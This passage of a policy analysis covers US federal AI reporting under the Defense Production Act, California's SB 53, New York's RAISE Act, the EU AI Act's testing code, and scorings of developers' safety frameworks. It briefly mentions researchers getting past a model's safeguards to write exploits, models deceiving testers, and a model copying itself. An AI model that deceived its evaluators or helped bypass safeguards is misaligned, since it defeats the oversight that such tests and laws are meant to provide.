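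More than seven months after sending out the survey, BIS was unsure how to handle the information, which it described as "extremely sensitive." It asked the public how it should collect and store the information.

### What came back

The fullest official account of the answers appears to be one sentence in a 2024 Commerce Department press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The department said developers had notified it of the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. It did not name the companies, say how many there were, or describe any results.

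The sentence also leaves out the ownership and protection of model weights, which the order had required companies to report. The department may have shortened the list for a press release. Even so, the public record does not confirm that developers answered the security questions, which are among the easiest to check without mature tests.

It is also unclear which models the test results covered. A month earlier, BIS had written that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If that was right, hardly any model on the market was large enough to require a report. The results may have come from unreleased models, or companies may have volunteered results for smaller ones. Tests of an unreleased model could have given officials an early warning, whereas tests of a released one might have repeated what the developer had already published in its model report.

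The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reason to show what it had learned from the pilot, because it needed to justify a permanent rule. Yet it supported its statement about models in use with public figures from Epoch AI rather than its own survey returns. Its estimate of between zero and 15 companies was also vague for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. Confidentiality may explain both, since even a precise count could reveal something when so few companies are involved. In the press release for the rule, the quoted officials described what reporting would help them understand and did not mention anything they had already learned.

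BIS also did not explain how it had checked the answers. The proposed rule included a procedure for correcting incomplete answers, but this would not necessarily catch false ones. Section 4555 would have let officials inspect books and premises or take sworn testimony, but neither the proposed rule nor the Commerce Department's statement mentions an inspection. Officials might have compared a developer's account of its training with the cluster reports, because a company can't perform 10^26 operations without a lot of hardware. They had no comparable way to check a red-team result except by repeating the test.

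BIS said the information was meant to support decisions such as whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, which models were secure enough for military products, and whether to invest in defences against hostile uses of AI. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, advised contractors that the government might use the survey to identify models fit for defence work. None of the official statements attributes such a decision to the survey responses. The pilot may have influenced the new conditions for clusters, but BIS did not explain why it changed them.

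On 23 July 2024 Aaron Holmes submitted a freedom-of-information request, *AI disclosures* (Holmes, 2024), through MuckRock, a website that publishes such requests and the replies. He asked for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and other companies had sent the Commerce Department under section 4.2. NIST handled the request, although BIS had run the survey. NIST replied with one line and an attachment, and the published correspondence contains no company filing.

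A request to BIS would probably have fared no better. Federal law lets an agency withhold records that another statute makes confidential, and BIS had promised to treat everything submitted under its rule as confidential on that basis. The agency could have published combined figures, such as the total number of training runs planned for the next six months, but the survey covered so few companies that a rival might have worked out individual companies' plans.

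### Does the Act reach this far?

An executive order can create a legal duty for private companies only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated, as Morrison Foerster explained. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, so the compulsory survey was lawful only if the Act covered the information he wanted.

The doubt arises from the Act's purpose, which is to serve the "national defense". Congress defined that term to cover military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities, as well as emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A survey of whether American factories can make enough artillery shells plainly fits. A question about whether a commercial chatbot could copy itself to another computer looks more like product-safety regulation, for which Congress had given BIS no general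 mandate. Morrison Foerster asked whether the Act covered these disclosures but did not answer the question.

BIS said in its proposed rule that AI models had become part of the defence industry, with manufacturers using them in aircraft, missile launchers, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. Dangerous capabilities were relevant because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the same models, and the defence industry would have to prepare for that.

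This reasoning is convincing for computing clusters and security, which are close to what an industrial survey normally covers. It is weaker for a commercial model that no military supplier intends to use, although the argument about adversaries still applies. It is weakest for the open-ended request for other information on safety, because almost any fact about an AI company could fall under that heading.

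The wording of section 4555 helps BIS somewhat, because Congress wrote that the authority "includes" industry studies, which suggests that they are an example rather than a limit. But information that BIS collects for any other reason must still be needed to enforce or administer the Act, so the authority again depends on the meaning of national defence.

Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that some Republicans called Biden's reporting requirements "overreach". A company challenging the survey might have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims sweeping power. Rozenshtein discusses the doctrine in relation to a far more forceful use of the Act. The argument would have been harder to win against a questionnaire for at most 15 companies, since the whole industry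 would have spent only about as much time answering it each year as two or three full-time employees work. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Biden's order ended.

### After January 2025

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a later order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, he told officials to review every regulation and other action that agencies had taken because of Executive Order 14110. BIS appears never to have issued a final version of its rule. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, contains only the proposed text. The reporting system never reached a second round of answers, which would have let officials compare a developer's plans with what it then did.

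The statute remained in force after the order, so Trump could have sent out his own survey, but there is no public sign that he has. In February 2026, his administration threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but not to obtain information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the company to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, while the company refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

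Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth was probably invoking Title I of the Act, which lets the president direct production and, on some readings, force companies to accept contracts. Biden had used only Title VII's power to collect information. Rozenshtein argues that Biden's precedent makes it harder for Anthropic to claim the Act does not apply to AI at all, but does not make every demand under it lawful. A modest reporting duty may thus have helped the government in a dispute over a much more intrusive demand.

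BIS acted on frontier models again in June 2026, this time through export controls. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before the company could share two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

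Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models could do the same. If the quarterly rule had been in force, BIS could already have held the company's earlier test results and a list of people to call with questions. Officials would have had more than 90 minutes of contact with the company to draw on, though no one can know whether they would have acted differently.

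The administration has mostly preferred cooperation. In May 2026, Reuters reported on voluntary agreements under which developers let the Commerce Department test their models (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

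In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force took a harder tone, calling reporting AI incidents a duty. Stan (2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other outlets' coverage of the announcement, mentions neither the Defense Production Act nor any other statute that would make the demand binding.

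Section 4555 might supply the missing authority. Congress last extended the Act to 30 September 2026, but the section preserves the president's right to information for two years after the Act lapses. That right might be less useful by then, because officials may ask only for what they need to enforce or administer the Act, and less of it would be left to administer.

Congress could remove the doubt by enacting a reporting duty specifically for AI. As of 1 December 2026, such a duty had been proposed only in bills. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would expand safety incident reporting and require disclosures and audits from companies that use AI to help build new models.

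## Legal texts: what the transparency laws require and what they leave to the developer

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring AI developers to report, but California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a method for judging catastrophic risk, but lets each developer choose the method. New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's text. The European Union also lets developers choose their tests, but sets requirements for how well they run them. None of these laws sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The texts show what a company must disclose and what it may leave out, but not how candid its documents are in practice.

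### SB 53, duty by duty

A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use.

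California's SB 53 specifies the topics developers must cover, and each developer decides what to put under them. One company could set its threshold for biological weapons at useful help to a biology student, another could set it at useful help to an experienced virologist, and both would comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

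The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company violates its own published framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer promises that 20 outside biologists will spend a month testing each new model, while another promises "appropriate expert testing". If each hires three biologists for two days, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

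A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this means it could drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. For the three weeks after the release, outsiders would be comparing the model report with a framework the developer no longer followed.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a model report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the company's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Anyone can check these facts but would learn almost nothing about safety from them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside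 evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework.

The statute sets no minimum length for these summaries. It also does not require developers to disclose how many testers there were, what skills and how much time they had, or whether they switched off the model's safeguards, though readers need these details to interpret a result. A sentence reporting that the model stayed below the company's own threshold might be enough. A developer that used no outside evaluators would only have to say so. The statute encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not oblige them to.

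Training compute is a more surprising omission. Whether a developer must comply with SB 53 depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations, yet none of the documents the law requires has to state how much compute the developer used, even though this is one of the facts auditors could most easily agree on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules, relied on Epoch AI's estimates, which in May 2026 put only three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A developer that keeps its compute figures secret could have another such model that isn't on the list. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend any changes to the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

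In SB 53's findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law requires developers to report under standard headings, but it does not standardise the measurements.

#### Confidential summaries of internal use

A developer must publish a model report only when it makes a model available to others, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring confidential reports to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

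A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, but its framework must cover internal use, and if it promised regular assessments in that framework, it has to carry them out. The frequency and depth of the summaries therefore depend largely on what the company chose to promise.

It is also unclear what Cal OES will do with the summaries of internal use. The agency must limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know. It must review incident reports, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries. It may pass incident reports and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the statute does not list the summaries among the documents it may pass on, or among the contents of its yearly public report. A developer could send all four summaries on time each year without any official outside the agency learning their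 contents. Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section has the same wording as the act that Newsom signed in September 2025.

#### Redactions, false statements and penalties

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The developer initially decides what to redact, and SB 53 has no procedure for the state to review that decision. SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to rely on other powers, such as a subpoena.

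SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

This exception protects honest companies from punishment for uncertain science, but it can also protect a company that relied on a weak test. Suppose a developer tests a model for two days, finds no dangerous capability and reports this accurately. Six months later, outside testers find one. The original statement was wrong, but the attorney general would still have to overcome the defence that the company honestly and reasonably believed it. The case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that staff had called the test too short. It would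 also be strong if the company had invented the test or changed its result, because records can show whether that happened.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, although the statute does not specify how to count violations. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic model report and avoid false statements, but SB 53 itself sets no fine for failing to do so.

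### From a release ban to a duty to describe

SB 1047 would have given public bodies more of the judgement. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have run the tests, but a court could have decided that a developer had tested badly or released a model despite an unreasonable risk. If a model caused harm, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of what its developer had spent on training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

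When he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom wrote that state regulation of AI "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security and miss smaller, more dangerous ones. SB 53 did not resolve this problem, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. The bigger change was that SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to meet a standard of reasonable safety.

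This change followed the advice of experts Newsom had consulted after the veto. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that developers disclose their models' risks, the safeguards they use, and the reasoning that connects the two. They argued that developers know more about their own models than anyone else, and that sharing what they know would let officials make informed decisions without stifling innovation.

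Some gaps in SB 53 come from opposition to the bill rather than doubts about the evidence. The Assembly committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential and removed the attorney general's power to update by regulation who was covered. Immature tests did not require any of these changes. For example, an agency can publish a summary of a test even if the test is poor.

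Other states moved in a similar direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several bills emphasised transparency more and liability less after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over it. CSIS found that the strictest bills had stalled, while those that became law resembled what companies already did. California's legislators acknowledged that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Writing the practice into law still matters, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework when it becomes inconvenient. AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

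### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

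Most of the remaining text is almost identical to California's, including the framework's ten subjects, the contents of the model report, the permitted redactions and the good-faith exception. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, differs in several places where California's law leaves developers the most freedom.

A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California's text doesn't include that phrase, so New York's attorney general has a stronger basis for challenging a one-sentence entry. In New York, a developer that wants to submit summaries on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the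 attorney general.

The office can also make rules, including additional requirements to report or publish information. It could order developers to disclose their training compute, the size of their test teams or the hours those teams spent on each model, without a new law. Cal OES has no comparable power. The New York provision is about reporting, though, so the office probably could not use it to prescribe a test or set a pass mark.

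The official codified version of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) was last revised on 3 April 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Large developers will share the office's running costs, which could make it easier to hire specialists who can read the reports, although the act does not set a number of staff. From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report, which can include recommended changes to the law and any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

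### What the EU requires of the tests

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. Providers (the Act's term for developers) have a basic duty to keep technical documentation and a copyright policy. According to CSIS, this applies to general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, and providers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's AI Office can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. In May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put about 18 models above 10^25 operations, compared with three above California's threshold.

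European officials can also obtain the compute figure that SB 53 leaves out. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The technical documentation must state the computing resources used in training, and the AI Office can request that documentation.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols existed when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to explain what providers should do in the meantime. Providers do not have to sign the Code and may show that they comply with the Act by other appropriate means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET, a research centre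 at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

Under this chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories will often need to use methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An appendix covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must try to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and guard against the model deceiving them. They may have to give the model more computing time, better software tools or further training.

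The number of attempts a test allows can change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 20 per cent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. A developer whose threshold is 50 per cent could allow one attempt and report that the model is below the threshold, and SB 53 would permit this if the developer's own framework did. A signatory to the Code would find this hard to defend if a real attacker could try again.

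The Code also expects qualified outside evaluators to assess a model, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access evaluators should get, including the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. In California and New York, a developer has to disclose only the extent to which outsiders took part.

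Even so, signatories write their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, so the Code restricts their choice of tests much more than the level of risk they can accept. Signatories also make the first judgement about what counts as state of the art, but the AI Office can dispute it. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to support its objections by demanding information and access to models.

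The public gets less information from the EU's system. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Researchers in Europe may therefore learn more from the document a company published for California, because they can't read the fuller one it sent to the AI Office.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
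|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | 10^25 operations for the main safety duties; the AI Office may add smaller models |
| Recipient | The public; Cal OES for internal use and incidents | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use and incidents | Mainly the AI Office |
| Publicity | Framework and model report public, with redactions; other reports confidential | Same | Under the Code, summaries where necessary |
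| Choice of test | Developer | Developer, which must describe it in detail | Developer, within state-of-the-art requirements |
| Choice of pass mark | Developer | Developer | Developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

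For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. California would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

Because the EU's rules reach more widely, companies well behind the frontier could have to meet testing standards written for the leaders. The experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that its duties would apply to between five and 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon include less advanced models too.

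### The compelled-speech objection

In the United States, a company can challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. A developer could argue that nobody knows how to measure whether a model might contribute to 50 deaths, and that California is forcing it to publish an opinion on a disputed question. This argument is stronger when the science is weaker, because courts are most tolerant of laws that require plain facts.

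US courts apply three main standards to laws that regulate speech, according to the legal-affairs publication Lawfare's account of the litigation over another California AI law. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law regulates speech because of its content. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it seldom can. Courts usually apply an intermediate standard to commercial speech. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

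The federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, has applied this distinction in several cases. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. In 2023 it stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists and regulators disagreed about the danger. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

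*NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, is probably the closest precedent. California had required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the state their reports on request. The Ninth Circuit found that this probably violated the First Amendment, even though the businesses would have written the reports in their own words. A developer could compare those reports with SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk. But the judges objected mainly because the harm was children's exposure to speech that the state disliked, and they indicated that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. California therefore has a good reply, because SB 53 is about deaths, injuries and damage to property.

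The first major test of an AI disclosure law was a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, another California law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish facts about their training data, such as when they collected it and whether it contains personal information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported in March 2026 that a federal court had found the law probably did not violate the First Amendment. But Lawfare notes that Judge Bernal examined the law more closely than courts traditionally examine disclosure rules. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

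xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A brief filed there in July, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell something, that facts about training data fall within it, and that the court should apply *Zauderer*. If the judges agree, California could make the same case for much of SB 53. A release date or a list of supported languages is plainly factual. A test result is also a fact if the company reports it as what happened in a particular test. The company's conclusion about catastrophic risk is harder to defend as uncontroversial.

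SB 53's loose wording may help it in court. A developer that considers its model harmless can publish that view, because the law does not prescribe any warning or conclusion. A compelled-speech challenge would be much stronger if the state required every developer to run one contested test and label its model dangerous above a certain score. A court could also strike down the risk summary requirement and keep the other duties, because the rest of SB 53 stays in force if one part is invalid.

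### Could federal law replace the state acts?

SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law overrides it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law, despite several attempts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

President Trump then tried other routes. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues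 that a president has no authority to cancel state law. He is right that an order to file lawsuits leaves a state law in force until a court rules against it, though the threat of a lawsuit may discourage other states from passing such laws.

Political pressure has had a more immediate effect in Utah. HB 286, a Republican bill with the same compute threshold as SB 53, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which later died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

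In Congress, representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI also wanted one national law. Under OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois acts into federal law and then stop the states from regulating separately. Developers would keep roughly their current duties, but New York's office could lose its power to add new ones.

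The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Duties already in force might have survived because of the word "new". Trahan's November revision would spare stricter state laws, so someone would have to decide whether, for example, California's public model reports are more protective than fuller reports that go only to a federal agency.

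Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for Trahan's version, although Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate in Washington that day, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, asked for one consistent national standard. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, objected to any three-year freeze on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

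## Readings of published documents: how complete and specific the frameworks and model reports are

Researchers were already scoring developers' disclosures before California made any of them compulsory, and the scores were low. In the most detailed scoring of safety frameworks, from December 2025, the best company got about a third of the points. Readers can tell from these documents whether a company has made a promise and how precise it is, but not whether the company keeps it.

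### How researchers mark the documents

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, produced that scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers using 65 weighted criteria and gives reasons for each of the 780 marks. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks and sets limits on them, what safeguards it applies, and who makes the decisions. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8 per cent.

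Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, but only 39 per cent for analysing risks and setting limits. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. Immature science is therefore a poor excuse for some of the gaps. A company can appoint a risk officer without better safety tests, yet the median score for having one was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

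Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote that a risk must not be "severe", or must stay "acceptable", without explaining how to measure it. For major decisions such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". An attorney general could do little to enforce such wording, because a company that has promised only to consider a pause can hardly break that promise.

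These percentages depend heavily on the scoring criteria. SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, using a scheme that several of the same researchers had written earlier. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in so young a field, and they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

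The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company conduct more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven experts to grade them on 37 indicators. The experts chose their own weights within each of six subject areas, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed.

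For this part of the index, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel assign the grades. Anthropic's 34 per cent and its B- are therefore based on much the same questions, applied to different versions of its policy. The agreement on who is ahead is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, and the absolute marks mean little.

Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's outlook more than disclosure. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, which only five of the nine did.

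In the index's section on risk assessment, reviewers graded companies on what they had disclosed about tests of their current flagship models, including how hard the testers tried to draw out each model's abilities and whether outsiders took part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's evaluations, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research. SB 53 would not necessarily require xAI to fill that gap, because each developer decides what to test.

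A third scoring began in October 2023, when university researchers marked ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their models, such as whether the company disclosed the wages it paid for data work. The average was 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which repeated the exercise six months later with 14 developers. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Secondary summaries give its average as 40 (aicatnews, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*) and the previous average as 58 (foxxelabs, *Stanford AI Index 2026*).

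Developers had probably become more secretive, but the 18-point drop overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the team tightened the criteria for several questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* also records that seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition, while the researchers prepared the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google that October, after the team had settled the scores. The edition covers models such as Claude 4 and Grok 3 and came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for the law but not as a test of it.

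In all three scorings, a developer that promises a yearly audit but never hires an auditor could get the same mark for that promise as one that keeps it. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also could not grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely publish that information, even though it is among the facts an auditor could verify most easily.

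### The same developers before and after 1 January 2026

Comparing successive versions of the same company's framework can show what SB 53 changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find from twelve developers, 43 in all, and traced each commitment from one version to the next in twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

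The table lists his counts for four developers' first numbered or dated revisions of 2026 alongside the developers' overall grades from the Future of Life Institute. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

| Developer | First framework | New documents around or after the start of SB 53 | Commitments added / strengthened / weakened in 2026 revision | Overall grade, winter 2025 and summer 2026 |
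|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025; Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | 26 / 4 / 56 | C+, C+ |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No revision of its older framework by September | C+, C |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | 11 / 10 / 6 | C, C |
| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | 57 / 13 / 11 | D, D+ |
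| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 2025; revised June 2026 | 10 / 10 / 24 | D, F |

All five companies had voluntarily described dangerous capabilities, safeguards and security before the law required them to. xAI's example shows that a company might need to add little. It published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found nine material changes from the August version. Five added new commitments, three strengthened existing ones, and one weakened an existing one.

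Meta's April framework contains 57 commitments that were not in its previous one, over half of the 104 new commitments in the table. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover internal deployment, which California's SB 53 requires, as the Future of Life Institute notes. But companies were also preparing for the EU's Code of Practice, which contains many of the same provisions, so nobody can credit these additions to SB 53 alone.

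The clearest addition is a new type of document written for regulators. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the new laws. The document is the company's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code. OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. This separation could make OpenAI's legal duties easier to find, but it also lets the company decide which of its promises a state can enforce.

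Legal requirements can also weaken a voluntary practice. Microsoft used to promise that it would discuss how its framework might need to improve every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months.

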